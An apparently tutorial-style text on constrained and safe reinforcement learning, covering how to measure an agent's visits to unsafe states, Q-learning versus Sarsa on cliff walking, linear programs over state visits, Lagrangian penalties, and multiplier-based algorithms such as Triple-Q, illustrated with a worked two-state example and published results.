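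Nobody knows ρ in a larger task, and a single number would not describe it anyway. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that mixing times, which measure how quickly a process approaches its long-run distribution, are hard to estimate in practice. The designer can avoid estimating either by treating each episode as one observation. If all episodes are equally long, the standard error is the standard deviation of the episodes' unsafe shares divided by the square root of the number of episodes.

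Suppose an agent gets stuck in an unsafe corner in half of its episodes and never goes near it in the others. A hundred episodes of 1,000 steps give 100,000 steps. If we treat those steps as independent, the standard error of the fraction spent in the corner is 0.0016. But the steps within an episode depend on each other, so the test has only 100 independent outcomes, and the standard error is about 0.05.

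A task that never ends has no episodes, so the designer cuts one long run into blocks. For the policy that is safe in S and risky in U, the shares from 50 blocks of 200 steps would have a standard deviation of about 0.106, and dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 0.015 again. Blocks that are too short underestimate the error, so the designer can keep doubling the block length until the estimated error stops growing.

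When episodes vary in length, the share of unsafe steps depends on whether each step or each episode gets equal weight. If one episode has 10 steps, all unsafe, and another has 90 steps, all safe, the share per step is 10% but the average of the two episode shares is 50%. Both measures are valid. When unsafe visits are rare, a test with no unsafe visits is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A policy that enters an unsafe state in 1% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent episodes without entering one.

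### Falls during training and after it

Cliff walking is a textbook comparison of Q-learning with Sarsa, the on-policy method that learned to avoid the whisky in the gridworlds. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses one point for every ordinary move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start, and the episode continues until it reaches the goal. Both agents explore with ε = 0.1 and do not discount rewards.

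Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. During training, Sarsa earns more reward per episode, because exploratory moves sometimes take the Q-learning agent over the edge.

The agent chooses its move at random 10% of the time, and a quarter of those choices go in any given direction, so one move in 40 is a random step towards the cliff. On the edge path, such a step leads to a fall from 11 cells (the start and the ten cells above the cliff), so the chance of at least one fall on the way across is roughly 1 − 0.975¹¹, or 24%. On a path along the top row, a single random step leads to a fall only from the start, and the chance is under 3%.

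The two agents differ because Sarsa updates each Q-value using the action the agent actually takes next, even when that action is exploratory. The cells beside the cliff get low values because the agent sometimes falls from them. Q-learning values the same cells as if the agent never moved at random, just as it did with the whisky.

Q-learning's assumption that the agent will always take the action it values most is true once exploration is off. The Q-learning agent then reaches the goal in 13 moves and never falls. An agent that follows the top row also never falls, but it needs 17 moves. A designer who judged the two policies by their falls during training would reject the Q-learning policy, even though it is equally safe and faster after deployment. If the designer gradually reduced ε to zero during training, both methods would learn the path along the edge.

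Training falls still matter if the training happens on a real robot. They can also be a sign that the policy has no margin for error. Suppose the simulator has no slips, but the deployed robot slips towards the cliff in one move out of 40. Even with exploration switched off, the edge path would then produce falls at roughly the rate seen in training. A designer can easily find such policies by running a second round of tests with exploration left on, provided they report the two rounds separately.

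### Visit maps in HASARD

In larger environments, a map of the agent's visits can show which route it has learned. HASARD, a benchmark released in 2025, has six 3D environments, each with three difficulty levels, built on a platform based on the video game Doom. In one of these, Precipice Plunge, the agent has to get down a cave, and higher falls incur higher costs.

Its developers trained several agents, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which here ignores cost, and PPOPID, a version that adjusts the price of cost during training to stay within a budget. The reward-only PPO agent leaps into the cave. PPOPID learns to follow the winding path down. These are averages over five training runs:

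| Level | PPO reward | PPO cost | PPOPID reward | PPOPID cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243.4 | 475.6 | 231.5 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 324.7 | 608.1 | 162.2 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 487.2 | 894.2 | 54.0 | 49.6 |

On level 1, PPOPID gives up 5% of the reward and avoids 91% of the cost. It loses much more of the reward as the task gets harder, reaching 89% on level 3. The cost depends on the severity of each fall, so a cost of 476 does not mean 476 unsafe steps.

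Both agents use policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, whereas Q-learning learns Q-values and acts greedily on them. The results illustrate how much a reward-only agent and a cost-limited one can differ, but they don't measure what Q-learning would do in the same cave.

The developers also mapped PPOPID's movements in Remedy Rush, where the agent must collect health items and avoid decoys. Each map covers the latest 1,000 episodes at one point in the first 100 million training steps. At first the agent wanders at random and bumps into walls. It then finds a risky strategy with high reward and high cost. Next it lowers the cost by hardly moving, then slowly extends its routes again while keeping the cost low. After the full 500 million steps on level 1, PPOPID averaged a reward of 38.2 at a cost of 4.9, while PPO averaged 50.8 at a cost of 52.4.

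### Comparing two policies

A comparison is fairest when both policies start from the same states and, in a simulator, encounter the same random events. Some starting states are more dangerous than others, so with different starts one policy could look safer by luck.

The designer also needs several training runs of each method, with different random seeds. More test episodes make the count for one trained policy more precise, but they don't show what policy the next training run would produce. Runs can differ widely when two actions have nearly equal values. In the version of the two-state problem where the reward in U is 1.01, small errors in an unfinished Q-table could leave one run with a discounted share of 9% in U and another with 81%. The average of 45% would describe neither run, so it is better to report the result for every seed.

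An agent can also easily keep its unsafe visits low by doing nothing. On level 2 of Remedy Rush, PPOCost, an agent that subtracts the cost from its reward, averaged a cost of 0.03. Its reward was 0.01, compared with 61.9 for PPO. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* reports similar behaviour in Island Navigation, the gridworld with water. An agent without safety information soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two states, which kept it out of the water but away from the goal.

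The clearest comparison is between two policies with about the same return. The designer can often find such a pair by trying several cost budgets or by saving and testing policies from several points in training. The policy with fewer unsafe visits is then safer with no loss of reward.

If no pair matches, the designer can still rank methods on both measures at once. *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022) sorts methods into fronts by their reward and their probability of being unsafe. Usually, the first front contains every method that no other method beats on both measures, the second contains those that only first-front methods beat, and so on. If we rank the level 1 averages for Precipice Plunge this way, using cost in place of the unsafe probability, PPOCost is on the first front, with a reward of 237.7 and a cost of 0.7. PPO is also on the first front because no method earned more reward. PPOPID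 is on the second because PPOCost had a higher reward and a lower cost. But PPOCost earned just 15.4 on level 3, so a ranking from one level is weak evidence about the next.

### How maps can mislead

The colours on a map of visits usually show each cell relative to the busiest one. Suppose an agent spends 90% of its time in one safe cell and the rest evenly across 20 unsafe cells. Each unsafe cell gets 0.5% of the visits and looks almost black. Another agent spends its time evenly across 100 cells, five of them unsafe, and those five appear at full brightness. The second agent looks worse, although it spends 5% of its time in unsafe cells and the first spends 10%. Using the same scale for both maps makes the colours comparable, but readers are still bad at adding up many dim cells, so the share of time spent in unsafe cells should appear as a number next to each map.

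Pooling visits from different stages of training can also produce a map that matches no policy the agent ever had. A single map of PPOPID's whole training in Remedy Rush, for example, would combine the random wandering, the risky phase and the phase when it hardly moved. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) avoids this in a version of cliff walking where the agent starts out imitating a teacher. It shows the policy and the estimated visits separately after 4,000, 8,000 and 50,000 steps, so the teacher's early influence does not obscure the later behaviour. Even a map of the latest 1,000 episodes comes from a policy that is still changing, so only a frozen policy gives a map of what the designer will deploy.

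A flat map also leaves out every part of the state except position. In HASARD's Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs a cost when its load is too heavy. Two agents could walk the same route and produce identical maps even if one carried a light load and the other was overloaded the whole way. Similarly, a map of the car's position on the motorway would not show its speed.

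When a hidden variable determines which states are unsafe, the designer can draw separate maps for its different values or plot something other than position. *Guided Safe Shooting* adds a histogram that sorts the visited states into ten bands by reward. Its Safe Acrobot task is a version of a standard problem in which an agent swings up a two-link arm. In this task, the safe methods visited states with a reward above 3 less often than the unsafe methods. A map of positions alone would not have shown how much of the high-reward region the constraint excluded.

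## Choosing a cost limit and finding the visits that meet it

If a trained policy spends too much time in unsafe states, the designer has to decide how much time is acceptable and then find the policy with the highest return within that limit. For a small task with known transition probabilities, the designer can find this policy without training by first solving for the visits and then working out the policy from them.

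### A linear program over visits

A *linear program* maximises a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits that are themselves weighted sums. A constrained MDP takes this form when the variables are the discounted visits d(s, a):

maximise Σₛ Σₐ d(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σₛ Σₐ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ B

Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every state s′

d(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

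The goal is to maximise the normalised return under two constraints. The first keeps the cost within the budget B, written as a share of discounted time. The second is the balance of visits, which *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) calls "conservation of flow".

The return is linear in the visits, and standard software solves linear programs quickly. The problem would be much harder with action probabilities as the variables. Changing the action in one state alters how often the agent reaches all the others, so the return is not linear in those probabilities.

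Suppose the designer of the two-state problem accepts at most 25% of discounted time in U. As in the forecast, d(U) = 0.09 + 0.72 q, where q is the share of steps with the risky action, and the normalised return is 1 + d(U). The best policy therefore uses the whole budget:

0.25 = 0.09 + 0.72 q, so q = 0.16/0.72 = 2/9

The agent takes the risky action 2/9 of the time, and its normalised return is 1.25. The reward-only policy gets 1.81 and the always-safe policy 1.09.

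To read a policy off the solution, the designer divides the visits to each state-action pair by the total visits to that state:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b)

One solution has d(S, safe) = 0.583, d(S, risky) = 0.167, d(U, safe) = 0.194 and d(U, risky) = 0.056. Dividing an action's visits by the state's total visits gives the probability of taking that action, so the agent takes the risky action in S with probability 0.167/0.75, or 2/9, and the probability in U is the same. In a state with no visits, any action will do. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that a policy computed this way can reproduce the discounted visits of any policy, including one that uses the full history. The agent therefore needs no memory to achieve the best possible return within the cost limit.

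The program has other solutions, because only the total share of risky actions affects d(U). Each of these policies has a normalised return of 1.25:

| Policy | Discounted visits to U | Long-run visits to U | Average stay in U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky 2/9 of the time in both states | 25% | 27.8% | 1.4 steps |
| Risky 8/27 of the time in S, never in U | 25% | 27.2% | 1.1 steps |
| Never risky in S, 8/9 of the time in U | 25% | 34.6% | 5.3 steps |

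A solver may return any of them. If U is an overheating motor, the designer should pick the second policy, which almost always leaves U after one step.

Ma and colleagues mention the shortcut of taking the action with the most visits in each state. It is safe to use only when the solution does not randomise. Applied to the last policy in the table, it would give "safe in S, risky in U", which spends 32.1% of discounted time in U and breaks the limit.

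### Setting the budget

In the two-state problem, every policy makes between 9% and 81% of its discounted visits to U, so a cost limit below 9% can't be met and one above 81% has no effect. Within that range, raising the limit by one percentage point adds 0.01 to the normalised return. On a larger task, the designer can find the lowest limit that any policy can meet by solving an ordinary MDP that minimises cost and ignores reward. Solving the program for several limits then shows how much return is lost at each one.

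The best policy also depends on where the agent starts. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal from every starting state, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with a constraint where no single policy is. The same happens in the two-state problem. If the agent started in U instead of S, the policy that takes the risky action 2/9 of the time in both states would spend 35% of its discounted time in U. To stay within the 25% limit, it could take the risky action only 1/12 of the time.

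A budget for discounted visits does not cap the long-run share either, as the table of policies shows. If the designer wants at most 25% of all steps in U in the long run, and the agent takes the risky action equally often in both states, the equation becomes 0.1 + 0.8 q = 0.25, and q falls to 3/16. The designer should also discount reward and costs at the same rate. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result by Eugene Feinberg from 2000 that even checking whether a policy can meet all the limits becomes NP-hard when there are many constraints with different discount factors. (For NP-hard problems, nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.)

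### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Of the four policies that take a fixed action in each state, only always-safe meets the 25% limit, as with the 20% limit earlier. The next lowest spends 32.1% of its discounted time in U. Always-safe is 16 percentage points below the limit, and the agent has to randomise its actions to use that margin.

The agent doesn't need to randomise in every state. According to *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), if some policy can meet all M constraints, there is an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy with one action per state. With one constraint, the agent needs to mix two actions in at most one state, as in the last two rows of the table.

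The agent could also randomise just once, at the start of each run, choosing always-risky with probability 2/9 and always-safe with probability 7/9. Its expected discounted visits would then be 2/9 × 81% + 7/9 × 9%, or 25%. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum studied how to write the visits of a randomised policy as a weighted average like this one, using the visits of non-randomised policies. But in the long run, 7 of every 9 runs would spend 10% of their steps in U and the other two would spend 90%. If each run were a different patient, the average would meet the limit while two patients in nine spent 90% of their time in the unsafe state. An agent that chooses the risky action with probability 2/9 at every step spends close to 27.8% of its steps in U in every long run.

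Some designers will not accept a policy that chooses actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a self-driving car, where random choices would make it harder to explain the car's behaviour and hold someone accountable. But banning randomness makes the search much harder. The post proves that checking whether any non-randomised policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. The proof turns a network of N points into an MDP where the agent moves along the links and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves the starting point. Two constraints force the discounted reward to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). A non-randomised policy can achieve this only by visiting every point once before it returns, and deciding whether such a tour exists is known to be NP-hard.

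### Planning with estimated transition probabilities

If a policy uses its whole budget, an error in the estimated probabilities can push it over the limit. Suppose the risky action leads to U with probability 0.9, but the designer estimates 0.8 from data. Under the policy computed from that estimate, the agent would take the risky action 25.4% of the time and spend 27.3% of its discounted time in U instead of 25%. Errors can also make an achievable budget look impossible to meet. With a budget of 10%, estimating the safe action's probability of leading to U as 0.12 instead of 0.1 would put the lowest achievable share of time in U at 10.8%, and the program would have no solution.

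*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) avoids the second problem by considering every set of transition probabilities that is plausible given the data and planning for the most favourable one. With high probability, the resulting policy exceeds each budget by at most a chosen tolerance. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints, so adding constraints requires few extra samples.

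However, the guarantee needs a very large number of samples. For the two-state problem with 10-step episodes and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the formula requires about 131 million samples for a tolerance of 0.4 unsafe steps per episode at 95% confidence. But 10,000 tries of an action are enough to estimate its chance of leading to U to within about 0.006, so the formula is far too conservative to use as a guide for a task this small.

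Ma and colleagues instead plan for the unfavourable case by adding an extra cost to actions that the agent has rarely tried. They prove that a policy that meets the cost limit under these inflated costs will, with high probability, also meet it in the real task. They acknowledge that the extra cost from their theory can be so large that no policy meets the limit, so in practice they use a smaller one, inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries.

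### Replacing the limit with a penalty

A designer can avoid the linear program by subtracting a penalty from the reward. To derive it, start with the normalised return and subtract a price λ, the *multiplier*, for each unit by which the cost exceeds the budget. For the two-state problem this gives

L = 1 + d(U) − λ [ d(U) − 0.25 ]

The term 0.25 λ is the same for every policy, so dropping it does not change which policy is best. What remains is the normalised return of an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λc. The unsafe state now pays 2 − λ, and the agent maximises

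1 + (1 − λ) d(U)

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the penalised problem is a plain MDP, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve. This makes the approach appealing, because only the reward that Q-learning receives has to change.

But no fixed λ reliably gives 25%. If λ is below 1, more visits to U mean a higher penalised return, so the agent spends 81% of its discounted time there. If λ is above 1, it spends 9%. At exactly 1, both states give the same penalised reward, so every Q-value is 10 and all policies are equally good. Raising λ from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore takes the agent from far above the 25% limit to far below it. Larger tasks may have several smaller jumps as λ rises, but no fixed λ reliably meets a limit that falls within one of them.

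Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong tool for non-negotiable requirements, partly because they take a lot of work to tune. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be removed, and it took seven complete training runs with different penalties to get acceptably close to that level.

A penalty that works may also stop working when the task changes. If the reward in U rose from 2 to 3, the switch would happen at λ = 2 instead of 1. With λ = 1.5, visits would jump from 9% to 81%, whereas a budget of 25% would still hold them to 25%. Ramirez and colleagues add that lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning even when it relaxes a safety requirement. Raising a stated budget is a visible change that others can question. Ramirez and colleagues don't object to penalties for soft preferences,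 where no particular level is required.

Trained systems show the same sensitivity. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot controllers, rejects a fixed penalty because the balance between reward and cost depends too much on a hand-picked λ. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an algorithm chooses λ, up to a maximum that the designer sets. On a simulated drone task, the average cost was 13.32 times the limit with a maximum λ of 2, 0.23 times the limit with a maximum of 5, and zero with a maximum of 10. On another task, where costs were already low, a high maximum reduced the reward.

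### When a penalty can recover the constrained optimum

The 25% policy is among the best policies at λ = 1. A penalty with the right multiplier gives the constrained optimum, provided the agent can randomise and picks the right policy among those that tie.

To find the right multiplier, the designer computes the highest L that any policy achieves at each λ, then picks the λ where this value is lowest. For λ below 1, the highest L is 1.81 − 0.56 λ, from the policy with 81% of visits in U. For λ above 1, it is 1.09 + 0.16 λ, from the policy with 9%. The minimum is 1.25, at λ = 1. It equals the best return within the budget, and this equality is called *strong duality*. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises with a larger budget. At λ = 1, allowing one more percentage point of visits to U would raise the return by 0.01.

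In a finite constrained MDP with a fixed discount factor, return and cost are both linear in the visits, so strong duality holds if at least one policy meets the cost limit and the designer allows every randomised policy. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) credits Paternain and colleagues with showing that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap.

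However, strong duality does not determine which policy to use, because always-risky also ties for best at λ = 1 and exceeds the budget. Both *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and *ReLOAD* (2023) call it the "scalarization fallacy" to assume that solving the penalised problem solves the constrained one. The designer needs a policy that stays within the budget and, if λ is above zero, uses all of it. *ReLOAD* notes an exception for extreme limits. For example, with a budget of exactly 9%, always-safe is the constrained optimum, and solving the penalised problem with any λ above 1 gives that policy.

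*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well on average. But a player who always chooses rock will lose as soon as the opponent notices. Likewise, always-risky does as well as any other policy at λ = 1, but at λ = 2 its L falls from 1.25 to 0.69. The 25% policy has an L of 1.25 at every λ because its cost equals the budget, so λ multiplies a difference of zero.

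A designer with only an ordinary MDP solver can still use this result. Solving with λ just below 1 gives the 81% policy, and solving with λ just above 1 gives the 9% policy. Averaging their visits with weights of 2/9 and 7/9 gives 25%. The division formula then turns the averaged visits into a single policy, which takes the risky action 5.6% of the time in S and 72% in U.

The argument can fail outside this linear setting, even with the right multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level between 0 and 1. As in the two-state problem, a penalty below 1 gives a solution that breaks the limit, and a penalty above 1 pushes sin x lower than the limit requires. At exactly 1, however, only the two extremes tie, and the correct answer between them has a worse penalised objective than either, so no fixed penalty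 can produce it.

### Limits on the visits to particular states

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a single limit over all states does not guarantee the safety of any particular state. For example, if the agent could make up to 25% of its visits to a group of ten unsafe states, all of those visits could be to the most dangerous one.

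Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) limit the density of each state directly in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A state's density is its discounted visitation divided by 1 − γ, so a 25% limit on U at γ = 0.9 is a density limit of 2.5. Each state can have a maximum, a minimum or both. An ordinary cost budget is a special case. A designer could get the same effect with a separate cost for every state, but Qin and colleagues point out that this becomes unmanageable when there are very many states.

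Their method relies on a duality between visits and Q-values. In the linear program, each limit on a state has its own multiplier, which changes the reward in that state. The Q-values then satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_b π(b | s′) Q(s′, b)

Here σ₊(s) is a penalty for visiting a state with a maximum density, and σ₋(s) is a bonus for visiting a state with a minimum density. Both are zero for a state whose density is strictly within its limits. An algorithm such as Q-learning can therefore use the adjusted reward. Between rounds of learning, the method estimates the densities from roll-outs and adjusts the penalties and bonuses for states outside their limits.

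In the two-state problem, the correct charge σ₊(U) is 1, the same as λ, and every policy ties again. Qin and colleagues prove that the adjusted problem and the constrained one share an optimal policy, but other optimal policies of the adjusted problem may violate the limits. Their convergence proof avoids such ties by assuming a strongly curved objective. When the objective is not curved, as in the two-state problem, they suggest adding a small extra term.

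One of their experiments uses Q-learning to route delivery vans through a network of service points. Without constraints, Q-learning sends the vans straight to the shipping centre and skips the other points. The designers want every service point to have a minimum density. Qin and colleagues compared their updates with a random search for good multipliers, which also used Q-learning to find the routes. With a minimum density of 0.5 and a time limit of 600 seconds, the results were:

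| Service points | Time with density updates | Distance with density updates | Time with random search | Distance with random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 s | 4.28 | 466 s | 5.12 |
| 20 | 5.3 s | 6.27 | Over 600 s | None found |
| 100 | 153.9 s | 14.06 | Over 600 s | None found |

With looser minimums, the search sometimes succeeded, and in one case it found slightly shorter routes (6.00 against 6.16) but took 527 seconds instead of 4. The experiment shows that guessing a hundred constraint weights at once is impractical. It does not compare density limits with ordinary cost limits, because both methods used density limits.

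In a larger experiment, Qin and colleagues simulated electric cars driving through Manhattan, with 1,024 road junctions and 137 charging stations. Each station had a maximum density to prevent crowding. They compared their density method with three earlier methods that limit expected cost, after converting the density limits into cost limits. Over 10 trials, all four methods kept enough charge in the batteries, but only the density method kept the stations within their limits. It also earned the highest reward. In a simpler task, where a Mars rover had to limit its time in one dangerous area, the density method did about as well as one of the earlier methods, so its advantage seems to come from having many limits to meet at once.

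Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the limits hold during training, and they saw occasional violations in the first iterations. A designer can tolerate these in a simulator, but on real roads they would mean overcrowded charging stations.

### Penalising only the excess

The penalty r − λc charges for every unsafe step, including those the budget allows. A different kind of penalty charges only for the amount by which the total cost exceeds the budget. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism. One common version squares the excess, and in the two-state problem the agent would then maximise

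1 + d(U) − β [ max(0, d(U) − 0.25) ]²

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For β of at least about 0.9, the best share of visits to U is 0.25 + 1/(2β). That is 75% at β = 1, 30% at β = 10 and 25.5% at β = 100. The visits approach the budget smoothly as β grows, with no sudden jump to 9%, although they always remain slightly above it. At the optimum, the charge for one more visit to U is 2β × 1/(2β) = 1, the correct multiplier. The penalty has found the right price by itself.

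Ordinary Q-learning cannot maximise the penalised objective directly, because the penalty depends on the visits of the whole policy and not on the current step. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the policy itself. The method estimates the current visits from a batch of runs and calculates how much the objective would change with one more visit to each state-action pair. It uses that change as a temporary reward to improve the policy a little, then repeats the process.

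The objective in their work is exploration. The agent receives no task reward and tries to spread its visits across states as evenly as possible, with evenness measured by entropy. In the Frozen Lake gridworld, it must also avoid four holes in the middle. A step in a hole costs 50, every other step costs −0.001, and the expected total cost must not exceed zero, so the agent can spend only about 0.002% of its discounted time in the holes.

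An agent that maximised entropy without the constraint did not avoid the holes. An agent trained with the penalty method avoided them and spread its visits elsewhere almost as evenly as the unconstrained agent. Wolf and colleagues also tested a primal-dual method, which adjusts a multiplier throughout training. Its cost kept swinging above and below the limit, and its final policy did not explore the whole grid.

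The comparison used 10,000 policies saved during the last 1,000 rounds of training, across 10 random seeds. The penalty method exceeded the limit by no more than 0.1 in 97.21% of them, compared with 65.33% for the primal-dual method. At a stricter tolerance of 0.01, the figures were 92.43% and 51.01%. Because a hole costs 50, the looser tolerance allows about 0.2% of discounted time in the holes, a hundred times the original limit. That is still very little time, but the 97.21% includes policies that exceeded the original limit.

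Choosing β was also fairly easy, because increasing it from 0.005 to 100 had little effect on the final policy. Training did take longer to settle, about 10,000 rounds instead of 2,200. The right β still depends on the scale of the cost. When Wolf and colleagues reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger β to get similar results.

Wolf and colleagues' proof that the final policy is close to optimal relies on strong duality and requires much larger batches of runs than the experiments needed. The comparison covers one primal-dual method, which they tuned themselves. Maximising entropy already favours randomised policies, so the results provide little evidence of how well the penalty would work for an agent that maximises reward and tends towards one fixed action in each state.

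## Training Q-learning to meet a cost limit

The linear program needs the transition probabilities, and a fixed penalty can move visits from far above the limit to far below it. If the probabilities are unknown, Q-learning can learn the multiplier λ from experience, along with the Q-values. The agent raises λ after exceeding the limit and lowers it after staying under. In the two-state problem, this brings the average share of visits to U to 25%, but only by alternating between policies that visit U much more or much less often than that.

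### Two tables and a multiplier

The agent keeps one Q-table for reward, Q_r, and another for cost, Q_c. It repeats four steps:

1. In state s, take the action with the highest combined value, Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a), apart from occasional random exploration.
2. Observe the reward r, the cost c and the next state s′.
3. Find the action b with the highest combined value in s′, and use it to update both tables:

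   Q_r(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_r(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q_r(s′, b) ]

   Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [ c + γ Q_c(s′, b) ]

4. After many rounds of steps 1 to 3, measure the share C of its time that the current policy spends in unsafe states, and compare it with the budget B:

   λ ← max(0, λ + β (C − B))

The step size β sets how fast the multiplier moves.

Both tables have to use the same action b. If each table used its own best action, the reward values in the two-state problem would be based on the agent always taking the risky action in future, which gives "risky" in S a value of 18.10. The cost values would be based on the agent always taking the safe action from then on, which gives the same choice a cost of only 1.62. No policy achieves both; the always-risky policy earns 18.10, but at a discounted cost of 8.10.

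A simpler design uses one table trained on r − λc, but every change in λ then makes the whole table out of date. With two tables, a new λ affects the next action, although the tables still have to learn the consequences of the new behaviour.

The multiplier λ has to change more slowly than the tables. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) explains that an agent that updates λ too often doesn't have time to solve the problem for each λ, so the process can diverge. If it updates λ too rarely, it spends a long time on policies that break the limit or give up too much reward.

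### The multiplier in the two-state problem

Suppose Q-learning has enough time between updates of λ to find the exact best policy for the current λ. The budget is 25% of discounted time in U, β is 0.1, and λ starts at 0. As long as λ is below 1, the best policy always takes the risky action and spends 81% of its time in U, so each update raises λ by 0.1 × (0.81 − 0.25) = 0.056. After 18 updates, λ reaches 1.008. The best policy now always takes the safe action and spends 9% of its time in U, so each update lowers λ by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.09) = 0.016.

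If the agent takes the safe action when the two tie, training goes like this:

| Policy number | λ | Best policy | Visits to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | 0 rising to 0.952 | Always risky | 81% |
| 19 | 1.008 | Always safe | 9% |
| 20 | 0.992 | Always risky | 81% |
| 21–24 | 1.048 falling to 1.000 | Always safe | 9% |
| 25 | 0.984 | Always risky | 81% |
| 26–28 | 1.040 falling to 1.008 | Always safe | 9% |

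Policy 29 starts from λ = 0.992, like policy 20, and the cycle of nine policies repeats forever. In each cycle, two policies are always risky and seven are always safe, so the average is 25%.

The 18 risky policies at the start raise the average for a long time. Since λ starts at 0 and never returns to 0, λ/β equals the total amount by which the policies so far have exceeded the budget. With λ close to 1, that total is about 10. Visits to U therefore average about 35% over the first 100 policies and about 26% over the first 1,000.

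This running average settles on the budget, but if training stops at an arbitrary moment and the designer deploys the latest policy, there is a 2/9 chance that the policy spends 81% of its time in U. The randomised policy from the previous section, which takes the risky action 2/9 of the time, is expected to spend 25% of its time in U in every run.

A smaller β doesn't help much. With β = 0.01, λ stays closer to 1, but two policies in nine are still always risky, as are all of the first 179. A cleverer rule for adjusting λ wouldn't let it settle either, because λ stops changing only when the cost equals the budget, and neither policy has exactly that cost. The designer can still get a single policy by averaging the visits of the saved policies and dividing as before.

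Real Q-learning doesn't find the exact policy before each update of λ, which makes the swings longer. If the agent's behaviour lagged ten updates behind λ, λ would climb to 1.57 before the agent first switched to the safe action. The process would then settle into a cycle of roughly 14 risky policies followed by roughly 49 safe ones. The better action is also harder to identify when λ is close to 1. At λ = 0.992, the combined values of the two actions in S are both about 10 and differ by only 0.006, so a small error in either table can reverse the choice.

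### Two ways to count violations

Whether this alternation meets the limit depends on how the designer adds up violations. Wei and colleagues use a signed sum, so episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. In a cycle of nine policies, the two risky ones are over by 0.56 each and the seven safe ones are under by 0.16 each. The sum is 2 × 0.56 − 7 × 0.16 = 0, so there is no violation by this measure.

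In *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints*, Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami (2020) count only the episodes that exceed the limit. Each cycle then adds 1.12 to the total, so the total grows without end. This count is usually fairer when each run affects a different patient or passenger.

The best policy within a cost limit may have to randomise, so Bai and colleagues use a version of Q-learning that randomises the first action of each episode. It sets the probabilities by solving a small game in which the policy maximises the combined value and the multiplier minimises it. From the second step on, the agent takes the action with the highest combined value.

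They prove that both the lost reward and the violations grow more slowly than the number of steps T. Adjusting a tuning parameter makes one grow more slowly and the other faster. For example, one setting makes lost reward grow like T^0.75 and violations like T^0.875. A method that alternated between 81% and 9% forever could not have this guarantee, because its violations would grow in proportion to T.

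### Triple-Q

Wei and colleagues call their algorithm Triple-Q, after its two Q-tables and a *virtual queue*, Z, which is a running estimate of how far the agent has exceeded the budget. The term "virtual queue" comes from the theory of communication networks, where jobs arrive at a queue and leave it. In Triple-Q, Z grows when the agent goes over budget and shrinks when it stays under.

The algorithm runs for K episodes of H steps. It follows the four steps above, with these differences:

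- The multiplier is Z/η, where η = K^0.2.
- The agent never acts at random. It adds a bonus to the estimates for actions it has rarely tried, which makes them look attractive until it has tried them more often.
- The queue changes only once per *frame* of K^0.6 episodes. With a million episodes, a frame lasts about 4,000 episodes and the multiplier changes about 250 times.
- At the end of each frame, Z grows by the estimated average cost per episode, minus the budget, plus a safety margin ε. It cannot fall below zero. The agent also restarts its visit counts, so that its step sizes are large again and the tables can adapt to the new multiplier.

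(Wei and colleagues actually write the limit as a minimum on a "utility". A cost limit takes this form if the utility of a step is 1 minus its cost.)

The margin ε makes the agent aim for a cost slightly below the limit. Early episodes may exceed the limit while the agent is still learning, and the unused margin in later episodes offsets the excess. This is how Triple-Q can guarantee that the signed sum of violations is zero or less by the end of training, both on average and with high probability.

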